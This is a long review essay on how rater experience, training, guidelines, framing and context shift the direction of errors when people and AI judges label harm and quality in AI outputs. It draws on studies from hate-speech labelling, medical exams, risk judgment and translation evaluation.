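
A rater's estimates may shrink towards what the rater expects instead of towards 50%. An experienced rater who knows that only 2% of answers are harmful could therefore underestimate the danger of an unusual one. Shrinkage also may not be the only reason people overestimate rare things. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that people overestimate the size of minority groups partly because rare people stand out in perception and memory. If appalling chatbot answers stand out in the same way, long practice at rating might give a rater more vivid examples without a better sense of how common such answers are.

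### Cues

A rater who cannot check everything in an answer relies on cues that seem informative. One novice might overestimate harm by flagging any cleaning advice that mentions bleach, yet underestimate it by approving a calm, fluent answer that recommends a dangerous combination of medicines. The theory predicts that the direction of an error depends on the cue, so neither novices nor experts err in one general direction. Researchers could test this by showing raters two versions of an answer that differ only in the cue, such as an alarming word that doesn't affect the advice.

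Kim (2026), in *Where Student Teachers Struggle*, reviews studies of essay marking in which novices gave too much weight to grammar and mechanics, and sometimes let their judgment of one quality affect their scores for others. Experienced markers gathered more information before deciding. Novices who mark this way would overrate a grammatical essay with a weak argument and underrate a good argument full of spelling mistakes. When people rate chatbot responses, overrating would probably be the more common error, since chatbots seldom make spelling mistakes.

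Experts rely on cues too. Thompson and colleagues find that fingerprint examiners' advantage lies mainly in recognizing that two similar-looking prints do *not* match, which requires them to disregard the resemblance. But focusing on the right details can make experts miss others. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, researchers hid an image of a gorilla in a fingerprint. Experts were less likely than novices to notice it, even though they spent an average of 108 seconds on the print, compared with 55 for novices. A chemist checking the reactions in a chatbot's answer might similarly overlook signs that the user was in distress.

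### Reference points

To give an answer a 3 out of 5, a rater needs some idea of what a 1 and a 5 look like. A newcomer may have only the guidelines and the last few answers to go by. A senior lawyer may compare a chatbot's contract with the best contracts they have read, and so give it a low score. A toxicologist who has treated severe poisonings may compare a mild irritant with those cases, and so give it a low danger score. Experience lowers the score in both cases, but it makes the lawyer harsher on the chatbot and the toxicologist more lenient.

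A reference point that lowers all of a rater's scores by the same amount should not change which of two answers the rater chooses, because the difference between their scores stays the same.

Experienced examiners can be more lenient than less experienced ones. Hyde, Fessey and colleagues (2022), in *OSCE rater cognition*, interviewed 31 consultants (senior doctors) in England, Scotland and Ireland while they watched videos of medical students taking practical exams. Of these, 22 had examined final-year students for more than six years and 9 had less experience of it, so the comparison is more about practice at rating than medical knowledge. The experienced examiners were more willing to forgive omissions, and some compared the student with newly qualified doctors, who are still learning, rather than with the best. The less experienced examiners followed the instructions more rigidly, feared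 letting an incompetent student through, and judged more stringently.

This is a plausible example of novice severity, but the cause is unclear. Fear could have changed the less experienced examiners' threshold for failing a student, the checklist could have given them different cues, and they may have had a different reference point. The finding about stringency also comes from interviews with the doctors, not from a comparison of marks. Every video showed a competent student, so the study could not test whether the experienced examiners would have been too lenient with an incompetent one.

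Raters may also get their reference points from their workplace. In *Cross-Atlantic differences in reading the same breast screening cases*, 16 American and 16 British radiologists read the same mammograms. The Americans correctly cleared 80% of the women who needed no follow-up, and the British cleared 88.9%. The researchers attribute the Americans' extra recalls to the criteria they used in the United States. American radiologists who read many mammograms did not differ significantly from those who read few.

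### Attributing a shift to experience

If a data vendor finds that its senior raters flag 6% of answers and its junior raters flag 12%, it may just be sending the two groups different answers. The best solution is to have everyone rate the same answers, as Molins and colleagues did. If that is impractical, random assignment gives each group a similar mix. In the pneumonia study, emergency departments assigned X-rays to radiologists almost at random, and the researchers checked that patients' characteristics barely predicted who would read their scan. If some radiologists had received sicker patients, they could have both diagnosed and missed more cases than equally skilled colleagues.

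Randomly assigning answers to raters doesn't make the raters comparable. In *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2024), younger raters were more likely to flag a post as sensitive. If a vendor's junior raters are also its youngest, a gap that seems to come from inexperience may come from age. Dismissals can also create a gap. If a vendor dismisses people for flagging too much, its senior raters will flag less, even if nobody has changed with practice. Following the same people over time would help, provided that the researchers include the early ratings of those who left.

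A developer can randomly assign raters to guideline training, but not to years of experience. Hyde and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a workshop for medical examiners increased the examiners' confidence but had no other benefit. Researchers cannot test the effects of domain knowledge or seniority this way, so they must use statistical adjustment and draw more cautious conclusions.

The mix of cases and the setting can also change a rater's threshold. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five highly experienced radiologists flagged between 18.5% and 34% of cases in a laboratory when they were free to flag as many as they wanted, compared with about 10% in Australian practice for a first screening. They may have expected the test to contain more cancers than usual, and they knew that no patient would be recalled. Researchers who compared experts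 in a laboratory with novices in their daily work could mistake this effect for an effect of expertise.

Even with comparable raters and cases, the vendor needs a reference standard to tell which group is wrong. Researchers also need the individual ratings, which developers may discard. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five judgments per comparison and kept the three that agreed most. This filtering may improve the labels, but it removes some of the consistent disagreements researchers would need to study the direction of errors.

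### Passing states

A rater's bias can also change during a single shift. Chew and colleagues distinguish lasting differences between raters, such as knowledge or strictness, from passing influences such as fatigue, distraction or hunger. In their data on sentence pairs, a rater one standard deviation more error-prone than average had about 1.35 times the average odds of a wrong label, and the corresponding figure for differences between labelling trials was about 1.25. These estimates are rough because there were only four raters, and they cover all errors without distinguishing their direction.

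Temporary states can still push errors in one direction if they affect many raters in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or distressing material could change which answers raters prefer. For example, rested raters might choose the warmer of two answers half the time and strained raters 70% of the time. If 40% of the judgments came from strained raters, the warmer answer would win 58% of comparisons, and collecting more judgments under the same conditions would not bring that figure back to 50%. The researchers offer a plan for testing this hypothesis but no evidence that the effect occurs. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that preference datasets seldom record how long a rater had been working or what they had seen beforehand.

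A developer could easily mistake fatigue for inexperience if new raters get the night shifts or the most distressing queues. The developer could check by giving each rater some answers more than once, early and late in a shift and on different days. If new raters flag more answers only at the end of a long shift, better hours may help them more than further training.

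## Judgments of risk and harm

Two studies of social media content reached opposite results on whether experienced raters see more harm than inexperienced ones. Zeerak Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016) compared crowd workers with feminist and anti-racism activists, whom Waseem treated as the experts. Both groups labelled tweets for racism and sexism, and the crowd workers were more likely to call a tweet hateful. Waseem then trained classifiers, which are programs that learn to apply labels to new items, on each group's judgments. The classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better, which agreed with earlier work, according to *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics* (Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh, 2020). That doesn't prove the activists were right, because a classifier can also do well when its training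 labels are consistent, even if they are consistently too lenient.

In the MetaHarm dataset, raters with more expertise flagged more videos as harmful. Ten trained communication students, 544 crowd workers and the AI model GPT-4-Turbo labelled 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless for Jo and Wojcieszak. Some videos got no usable label, either because YouTube had removed them or because no majority agreed on a label. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

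| Rater | Harmful, out of all videos | No yes-or-no label | Harmful, out of labelled videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained students | 77.8% | 5.2% | 82.1% |
| Crowd workers | 65.2% | 12.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54.0% | 5.7% | 57.3% |

The students flagged 12.6 percentage points more of the videos than the crowd workers did, but the gap shrinks to about 8 points without the unlabeled videos.

The crowd workers also disagreed with the students about which videos were harmful. Jo and Wojcieszak took the students' labels as correct and measured how well the other labels matched them using the area under the curve (AUC). For yes-or-no labels, this is the average of the share of harmful videos that a rater flags and the share of harmless ones that they clear. Guessing gives 0.5, and the crowd workers got 0.52. Together with the flag rates, this implies that they flagged about 75% of the videos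 that the students considered harmful and about 71% of those they considered harmless. Out of 100 videos, they missed roughly 20 that the students flagged and flagged roughly 13 that the students cleared. By the students' standard, the crowd workers therefore flagged too few videos overall, but the shortfall was small compared with the total number of disagreements.

Haste may explain some of this. The crowd workers took a median of 18 minutes to label 25 videos, or about 44 seconds each, and they barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21). The students agreed on 88% of the videos that more than one of them labelled, although two raters who each flagged 82% of videos at random would agree about 71% of the time.

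### Why the two studies might disagree

The simplest explanation is the mix of items. Jo and Wojcieszak collected potentially harmful videos, using 169 search terms, a list of suspect channels and existing collections of conspiracy theories and misinformation. When most items are harmful, a careless rater has far more chances to miss harm than to raise a false alarm.

Hateful posts are usually a minority. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) reports that fewer than 3% of tweets are hateful. Searching for particular words can raise that share considerably, and it was 31% in a dataset that Waseem compiled with Dirk Hovy. If the students would have flagged 31% of a set of videos, and the crowd workers made errors at the same rates as before, the crowd workers would flag about 72%, which is 41 points too high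 instead of 8 points too low. At those error rates, the crowd workers would flag too many videos whenever the students would flag fewer than about 74%.

The real error would probably be much smaller than 41 points, because even the "harmless" videos in MetaHarm had come up in a search for harmful ones, and crowd workers would surely judge an ordinary cooking video harmless more often. The direction of the error could still reverse.

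The definition of harm could also matter. MetaHarm's list of harms includes video-game footage, gambling and clickbait titles such as "You won't believe". Someone without training might find these annoying but not harmful. The students reported clickbait most often, whereas the crowd workers most often reported false or misleading information. Guideline training may have taught the students to flag things they would otherwise have let through.

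Definitions of hate speech may have the opposite effect, because they are often narrower than the ordinary idea of offensiveness. When Rahman and colleagues piloted their labelling project, crowd workers marked many tweets about pornography as hateful, and the researchers had to revise the guidelines. If Waseem's crowd workers also mistook offensive posts for hateful ones, that would explain why they flagged more than the activists.

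The experts in the two studies also had different kinds of expertise. Waseem's activists had domain knowledge, while MetaHarm's students had guideline training and four months of labelling practice. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak, 2024), a companion paper to MetaHarm, describes the two human groups only as trained and non-trained. Within MetaHarm, the student label for most videos came from one person, while the crowd label was the majority view of three workers.

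The two studies are good evidence that the direction of errors can differ, but only weak evidence about why. None of these explanations has been tested, because neither study varied one factor while holding the others constant. A researcher could test the effect of training by giving it to a random half of the crowd workers, and the effect of the proportion of harmful videos by varying it across the sets that raters see.

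### Age and education

Age and education are easy to confuse with expertise. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 136,000 labels that more than 8,000 American crowd workers gave to social media posts. Raters with PhDs tended to flag less hate than other raters of the same posts, while those with only a high school education tended to flag more. Teenagers and young adults flagged less, and middle-aged and older raters flagged more.

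These are differences between groups, not errors. The researchers had no reference standard, and they point out that a group that flags more may have noticed something that others missed. To measure the direction of a difference, they counted only the pairs of labels on which two groups disagreed:

intensity = (pairs where the group saw more hate − pairs where it saw less) / all pairs that disagree

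If raters with PhDs disagreed with other raters in 100 pairs, seeing more hate in 40 and less in 60, the intensity would be (40 − 60)/100, or −0.2. Most of the statistically significant values were between −0.35 and +0.35, so the disagreements usually leaned only mildly in one direction. Some groups disagreed often but had an intensity near zero because their disagreements went in both directions.

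Only 89 of the raters had a PhD, and the data don't show whether any of them had studied hate speech. The analysis examined each characteristic separately, so it doesn't show whether education matters among people of the same age. The finding about age isn't universal, since younger raters were *more* likely to flag posts in *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media*.

Al Kuwatly and colleagues found a similar pattern for education in comments from Wikipedia. They trained two sets of classifiers on the same comments, one with labels from people who had at most finished high school and the other with labels from people with more education. The first set caught more personal attacks and was about as good at recognizing harmless comments. This result and Waseem's don't really conflict, because formal education isn't the same as experience of anti-racism work. But together they show why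 it is too simple to say that expert labels make better classifiers.

A rater's tendency to over-flag or under-flag can also depend on which group a post is about. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 American adults with no special training to judge 56 posts about eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and communists. The participants also rated the intelligence of a typical member of each group on an eight-point scale. Each extra point went with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group, or about 23% more from the bottom of the scale to the top. The researchers had chosen posts on which expert raters disagreed, so the effect may be weaker on clear cases. Still, a novice's average flag rate could look normal while they under-flagged attacks on the groups they considered least intelligent.

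Giorgi and colleagues tested whether four small open AI models could reproduce such differences when told to answer as, for example, a young rater or one with a PhD. In the model they examined most closely, the direction and strength of the differences had almost no correlation with those of real raters (−0.1). Larger models might do better, but a developer hoping to save money this way would have to check them against people.

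### Risks with known frequencies

Death rates give researchers a measured reference standard, which hate-speech studies lack. In Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues' *Judged frequency of lethal events*, people overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimated that of common ones. They also judged some causes to be more frequent than equally common ones, possibly because those causes were more memorable or got more exposure.

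Medical knowledge makes such estimates more accurate but does not remove the tendency to overestimate. Christensen-Szalanski, Beck and colleagues (1983), in *Effects of expertise and experience on risk judgments*, asked 23 physicians and 93 undergraduates to judge the risks of several diseases. The physicians were substantially more accurate, but both groups overestimated the risks, in different patterns. In both groups, people who had encountered more people with a disease gave higher estimates of its risk. The physicians also gave higher estimates for diseases that medical journals covered more, but that link was too weak to hold in a further analysis.

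Giorgi and colleagues suggest that exposure has a different effect on judgments of hate speech, and that younger people may flag less because they are used to toxic language online. Perhaps the difference lies in what people are exposed to. Someone who reads insults all day rarely sees anyone come to harm, whereas a physician meets the patients who became ill and not the many people who stayed well. By this reasoning, a rater who had read thousands of chatbot answers about mixing cleaning products could become relaxed about them, while a poisons specialist could overestimate how often they lead to an injury. None of these studies tested this idea on AI feedback.

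A later study found an even smaller advantage for experts. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, compared university students with underwriters, who assess risks for insurance companies. The underwriters did better on several measures, but not by much. Both groups overestimated the chance of dying from a condition, and also the chance of dying from it among people who had it. (Wright and colleagues count only one earlier study of how accurately experts and lay people judge the size of a risk, which seems to overlook the physicians.)

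Both groups also underestimated the *ratios* between risks, although they were quite good at putting the risks in order. Here is an invented example of how those findings fit together:

| | True risk | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Hazard B | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |

The judge overestimates both risks and thinks B is only 10 times as dangerous as A, when it is really 100 times as dangerous, but still knows that B is worse. If raters of AI outputs have the same difficulty, they may be better at picking the more dangerous of two answers than at scoring how dangerous each one is. They could also flag too many answers if the guidelines tell them to flag anything above a stated probability of harm.

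*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies that compared experts with the public, and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts differed from the public in social and demographic characteristics that are also associated with different views of risk, so expertise might not have caused any differences in their judgments. The review is better read as a criticism of the evidence than as proof that experts have no advantage, since the physicians in the 1983 study were clearly more accurate than the students.

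### The wording of a risk

The wording of a question sometimes determines the direction of an error. Suppose a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and officials can either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain option. If the same choice is described as one between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, most people choose the gamble. The outcomes are identical, so a consistent person would choose the same option both times. Psychologists call this shift in preference a framing effect.

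Experience can make framing effects larger. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, a study led by the psychologist Valerie Reyna, American intelligence agents, college students and adults who had finished college answered 30 problems of this kind. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their choices. The other adults were mostly about as biased as the students, and less biased than the agents. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*, the 36 agents were more willing than the students to gamble with lives when the problem described deaths.

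The researchers attribute this to experienced people relying more on the gist of a situation. When the options describe people saved, the gist is a choice between some people certainly living and perhaps nobody living, which favors the certain option. When the options describe deaths, the choice is between some people certainly dying and perhaps nobody dying, which favors the gamble. When the researchers changed the experiment based on this theory, the students became as biased as the agents.

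Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, gave similar problems to 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. Both groups showed framing effects. The accountants had no special protection on business problems, even though they work with probabilities and expected values. Expertise failed to remove the bias in both studies, but the evidence here that it increases the bias comes from a small group of agents, so it would be a stretch to conclude that experts in general are more prone to framing.

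Framing doesn't consistently make raters see too much harm or too little, but it could still affect what they flag. For example, they might treat an answer saying that 99% of patients have no reaction to a medicine differently from one saying that 1% have one. Asking raters whether an answer is safe instead of whether it is harmful might have a similar effect. Both are guesses, since the agents and accountants made choices and did not flag anything. A developer could check by randomly giving each wording to half of the junior raters and half of the senior ones.

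### Safety labels for AI outputs

Studies of AI outputs come closer to the actual task, but they leave the direction of rater errors unclear. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), 17 pairs of students in a graduate language processing course sent prompts to three small AI models. For each prompt, the students compared the harmfulness of the three answers on a scale from 0 to 3. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, then rated the answers to 85 of the 984 usable prompts.

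The researchers compared the rankings using a measure that is 1 when two rankings are identical. The students scored 0.66 with the experts and 0.67 with the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores measure only similarity, so they don't show whether the students saw more harm than the experts. The published averages for the students cover all the prompts, not just the 85 that both groups rated.

This comparison also calls for caution because the researchers left out misinformation and factual errors, which require outside knowledge to judge. That was sensible for a student project, but it removed the cases where a specialist would have the clearest advantage, such as a wrong dose in a confidently worded answer. The experts may have known the project's criteria better than the students did, but the ratings did not require the knowledge of a doctor or a chemist.

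In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 transcripts for defense and 50 responses for harm, without seeing which model had produced them. They agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.91 and 0.85, far above those of the psychiatrists who rated mental-health advice. Experts in a sensitive field can evidently apply a common standard in at least some tasks.

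The experts were compared with an AI judge, not with human generalists. The judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for defense and 0.63 for harm, but its scores averaged 23.8 points higher for defense and 18.4 points higher for harm. These gaps varied from item to item, so they could also distort comparisons. On defense, the judge understated the danger most in the transcripts that the experts considered least safe. On harm, its scores were closest to the experts' where the content was most harmful.

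AI judges were also more lenient than people in Atil and colleagues' study. For one of the small models, the students found 61% of answers harmful, and the AI judge closest to them found 56%. GPT-4-Turbo likewise flagged the fewest videos in MetaHarm. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may be more or less lenient. A gap between people and machines also doesn't show how junior and senior raters differ.

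### What to expect from a new flagging task

Suppose a developer can hire either generalists or electricians to flag dangerous chatbot answers about home electrical repairs. The electricians' seniority barely helps predict which group will flag more answers. An electrician may clear an alarming answer because the procedure is routine, and flag a reassuring one because it never mentions switching off the power. Whether electricians flag more or fewer answers than generalists depends on how many of each kind the chatbot writes.

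Other facts about the task are more useful for predicting the direction of errors. If dangerous answers are rare, signal detection theory predicts that generalists who struggle to recognize them will flag too many, unless they are so unsure that they hardly ever flag anything. If the guidelines count things that most people wouldn't consider dangerous, such as a missing reminder about local permits, raters trained in them should flag more than untrained ones. If the guidelines count only a risk of serious injury, training should reduce flags. If raters must estimate how often an answer would lead to injury, both groups may well guess too high when injuries are very rare.

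These predictions are weak enough that a pilot is worth the money. The developer could give both groups the same 300 answers, drawn at random from real use. Suppose they disagree on 50. If neither group was more inclined to flag answers, each would have flagged about 25 of those, give or take three or four. If the generalists flagged 35 and the electricians 15, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, and the intensity would be +0.4 for the generalists, stronger than most differences Giorgi and colleagues found. The developer would then need to investigate the 50 answers to find out which group was wrong, for instance by testing the repairs on a disconnected circuit. If a later version of the chatbot gave more or less dangerous advice, the developer would need to run a new pilot.

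## Judgments of quality

Experience may make a rater score every answer lower, a habit called severity, or favor a different kind of answer. Severity cancels out when one rater compares two answers. A difference in preference is more serious because novices and experts may then prefer different answers.

Most of the evidence on severity comes from exam marking, so it applies to AI feedback only by analogy. The evidence on preferences is closer to AI feedback, because those raters judged both machine-written and human-written text.

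### Severity in exam marking

Hyde and colleagues' interviews suggested that inexperienced medical examiners are the stricter ones. Studies of actual marks give a less consistent picture.

*Rater severity differences in English language as a second language speaking assessment* (Mohd Noh and Mohd Matore, 2022) studied 164 English teachers in Malaysia, who each scored recordings of six pupils taking a speaking test. The pupils answered interview questions, told a story from pictures and held a discussion. Each pupil received seven scores from 0 to 5, covering vocabulary, grammar and communication.

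Different teachers heard different pupils, so a low average could come from a strict teacher or from weak pupils. To separate the two, the researchers used a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates ability and severity together:

log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = pupil's ability − difficulty of the task − teacher's severity − height of step k

The result is in logits, or logarithms of odds. One extra logit of severity divides the odds of giving the higher of two neighboring scores, rather than the lower, by about 2.7. If one teacher is equally likely to give a pupil a 3 or a 4, a teacher who is one logit more severe and gives one of those scores would choose the 4 only 27% of the time.

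The published severities are 0.03 logits for teachers who had rated this exam for four to six years, −0.06 for those with one to three years' experience, and −0.20 for those with none. At face value, more experienced raters are harsher, but the numbers of scores do not match these experience labels. Each teacher gave 42 scores (seven for each of six pupils), which limits how many each group could have given.

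| Rating experience | Teachers | Most scores they could give | Scores in the published row | Severity in that row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 2,646 | 1,837 | −0.20 |
| 1–3 years | 44 | 1,848 | 2,384 | −0.06 |
| 4–6 years | 57 | 2,394 | 2,607 | 0.03 |

Forty-four teachers cannot have given 2,384 scores. The numbers fit if the labels are in the wrong order and the 44 teachers gave 1,837 scores, the 57 gave 2,384 and the 63 gave 2,607. In that case, the teachers with no experience were the most severe and those with one to three years were the most lenient.

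The results for teaching experience have the same problem. The published table lists teachers with more than 20 years of experience as the most severe, but the counts fit only if the labels are reversed. Mohd Noh and Mohd Matore write in their discussion that severity tends to fall as teaching experience rises, which agrees with the reversed labels. The labels are therefore probably wrong in both tables, and the study is poor evidence that practice makes raters harsher.

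The groups hardly differed, whichever labels are right. The two extremes were 0.23 logits apart, or about a tenth of a point on the 0–5 scale. Teachers with similar rating experience differed from each other far more, with a standard deviation of roughly one logit, judging from the published reliability figures. Attending rater training made no significant difference. A developer looking for severe raters would learn more from a few dozen of each person's scores than from their experience or training.

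The differences were also small in a practical exam for medical students in Sydney. In *Examiner seniority and experience are associated with bias when scoring communication*, Chong, Taylor and colleagues (2018) analyzed the marks that 237 examiners gave to 517 second-year students. Senior doctors gave an average of 7.31 out of 10 for general communication, and junior doctors gave 7.47. For clinical communication (taking a medical history), the averages were 7.19 and 7.37. Neighboring grades were two marks apart, so a gap of 0.16 is equivalent to senior doctors choosing the next grade down on about one criterion in twelve.

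For physical examination skills, the gap was only 0.07 and was not statistically significant. Chong and colleagues suggest that examining a patient follows a well-documented method, which leaves examiners little room for interpretation, whereas doctors can keep improving their communication throughout their careers. Senior doctors who use their own skills as the standard would then be harshest about communication. This explanation is plausible, but the two gaps may not really differ. The 95% confidence interval for physical examination runs from −0.08 to 0.22, so the true gap could be as large as the one for communication.

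Marks didn't rise or fall steadily with examining experience either. Doctors who had examined more than five times gave lower marks for general communication than first-timers (7.30 against 7.44), but those in between gave the highest marks (7.51). The examiners saw different students, and there was no independent measure of the students' ability, so we can't tell from these marks which group was right.

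Zimmermann and Kadmon (2020), in *Standardized examinees*, came closer to a reference standard by scripting the performances. They trained medical students in Heidelberg to act as excellent or borderline candidates, then showed videos of the same four performances to ten experienced and ten inexperienced examiners. They wrote the borderline script to earn 16 to 18 points out of 25, with 17 needed to pass. Experienced examiners gave the borderline candidates an average of 15.15 points, and inexperienced examiners 13.50. The two groups' scores for the excellent candidates did not differ significantly.

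Judged against the script, both groups scored too severely, the inexperienced examiners more so. But the actors did not always follow the script. When the researchers first tried out the performances at three exam stations, examiners rated the borderline ones as borderline in only 6 of 18 run-throughs and as poor in the rest. The videos came from the station where the actors kept closest to their instructions, but those performances may still have been worse than intended. If they deserved 14 points, the inexperienced examiners were nearly right and the experienced ones were too generous. The study also counted examiners as experienced if they had examined at least three times or had more than five years of clinical work, so it can't separate the effect of practice at examining from that of clinical seniority.

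Both groups shared another error. The scripts gave excellent and borderline candidates the same social skills, but the examiners rated those skills 4.80 out of 5 for the excellent candidates and 4.13 for the borderline ones. Weak medical answers seem to have lowered the social skills score. If raters of AI outputs do the same, a factual mistake could lower a chatbot's score for tone, whoever does the rating.

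### Why the direction changes

The Sydney and Heidelberg results are opposite, but the examiners had different tasks. The average marks in Sydney were all above 7, the mark for a clear pass, so the examiners there were mostly judging how good a competent student was. An experienced doctor has a lot of freedom to apply a demanding personal standard to that question, particularly on an open-ended skill like communication.

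The Heidelberg examiners used a checklist that gave five points for a complete answer, three for one completed with help, and one for an answer that was still incomplete. The two groups disagreed only about the borderline candidates, whose answers were hesitant and patchy. A beginner who is unsure whether such an answer counts may score it strictly. Zimmermann and Kadmon similarly suggest that inexperienced examiners may be less confident in classifying poor performances and therefore mark them too low.

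If these explanations are right, the same AI developer could see both patterns. Senior editors might mark down good emails for their style, while new raters might fail half-correct physics solutions that an experienced teacher would pass. This is a guess, because no study here varied both the quality of the performance and the kind of criterion.

Severity matters most when different raters score answers that will later be compared. Suppose two answers to a prompt deserve 4.0 and 3.8. A rater who is half a point too severe scores the better answer 3.5, and an accurate rater scores the other 3.8. If the developer converts these scores into a comparison, the reward model is trained to score the worse answer higher. The developer can avoid this by having the same person score both answers, or reduce it by estimating each rater's severity and correcting for it.

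### Crowd workers and professional translators

Asking for comparisons doesn't help if novices and experts prefer different things. Machine translation was an early example. In 2018, researchers reported that a system had matched professional translators on Chinese news articles, based partly on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues reanalyzed the same translations in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) and concluded that the apparent tie came from weaknesses in the evaluation.

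Läubli and colleagues cite earlier work, led by Sheila Castilho and covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did, for both fluency and faithfulness to the original. The crowd workers also made very few corrections when asked to edit the translations. Castilho's team argued that people without translation training may miss subtle differences and, when a translation is hard to improve, tend to accept it as it is.

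Läubli and colleagues had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers, who counted as the non-experts, rank a human translation and two machine translations of 299 sentences. They converted the rankings into a score for each translation. In the professionals' rankings, the human translation scored 1.05 higher than the better machine translation. In the researchers' rankings, it scored only 0.38 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

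The non-experts' smaller gap could come from random errors rather than a bias towards machines, but random errors should shrink all the gaps by a similar proportion. The non-experts' gap between the two machines was 69% as large as the professionals', while their gap between the human and the better machine was only 37% as large. This hints at some extra tolerance for the better machine, although five raters are too few to establish it.

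*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared crowd workers with professional translators on a much larger scale. Both groups gave scores from 0 to 6 to translations from a 2020 competition, including several by people. For each language pair, the table shows the human translation and the machine translation that the crowd workers scored highest.

| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals | Difference |
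|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, human | 5.31 | 5.16 | −0.15 |
| English to German, machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | −1.16 |
| Chinese to English, human | 5.09 | 4.34 | −0.75 |
| Chinese to English, machine | 5.11 | 3.98 | −1.13 |

The professionals were harsher than the crowd on all four translations, but they marked the machine translations down much more, which changed the ranking. In Chinese to English, the crowd ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, while the professionals ranked both human translations highest. The difference was smaller in English to German, where the crowd still ranked human translations first and second.

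The crowd's Chinese-to-English ranking is better evidence that the raters could not tell the translations apart than that they strongly preferred machine translations. All ten average scores fell between 4.83 and 5.11, so small chance differences could have changed the order.

Linguists had paraphrased the third human translation into German, changing the words and sentence structures as much as they could. Crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations, while professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues take this as evidence that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. A rater of chatbot answers might similarly favor a summary that repeats the source's wording, because it takes less effort to verify.

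Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professionals mark every error they found in a passage, up to five, instead of giving an overall score. A major error counted for 5 points, most minor ones for 1 and a minor punctuation error for 0.1, while a passage too garbled to analyze counted for 25. The resulting rankings differed considerably from the competition's official ones. One human translation from Chinese rose from ninth place to second, and the paraphrased German one rose from tenth to third.

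These changes had causes besides expertise. The competition's Chinese-to-English raters were crowd workers who compared each translation with another English version, without consulting the Chinese original. Its English-to-German raters included some translators. Raters who mark individual errors also have to justify a low score, which makes it harder to penalize a translation merely for being unusual.

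The amount of text shown to raters affects professionals' judgments too. Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators which of two translations better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese original. When shown isolated sentences, the translators chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human translation 41.4%, with the rest tied. This difference was not significant. When shown whole articles, they chose the machine translation 37.0% of the time and the human translation 52.0%. One machine translation called an event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next, which is obviously inconsistent only when both sentences are visible. A developer who pays for experts but shows them only fragments may lose much of the benefit of their expertise.

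These translation systems are obsolete, so their rankings are only of historical interest. But the way the raters disagreed is still relevant to any output that reads smoothly but contains errors only a specialist can see.

### Two kinds of reader, and a reversal

Judgments of literary quality can't be checked against an original text, as translations can, and here experts and general readers reached opposite conclusions. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 28 writers from leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs and 516 general readers with college degrees. The MFA writers and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Raters then chose the better written of two passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

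The models first worked from a prompt containing 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

| AI text compared with human text | MFA-trained readers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% |
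| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |

Across the three prompted models, MFA-trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. Random choices can pull a group's preference towards 50% but not past it, so carelessness alone can't explain the general readers' result. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. But the general readers' preference varied by model and was absent for Gemini. They also barely agreed with each other, with a kappa (an agreement measure read like Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers.

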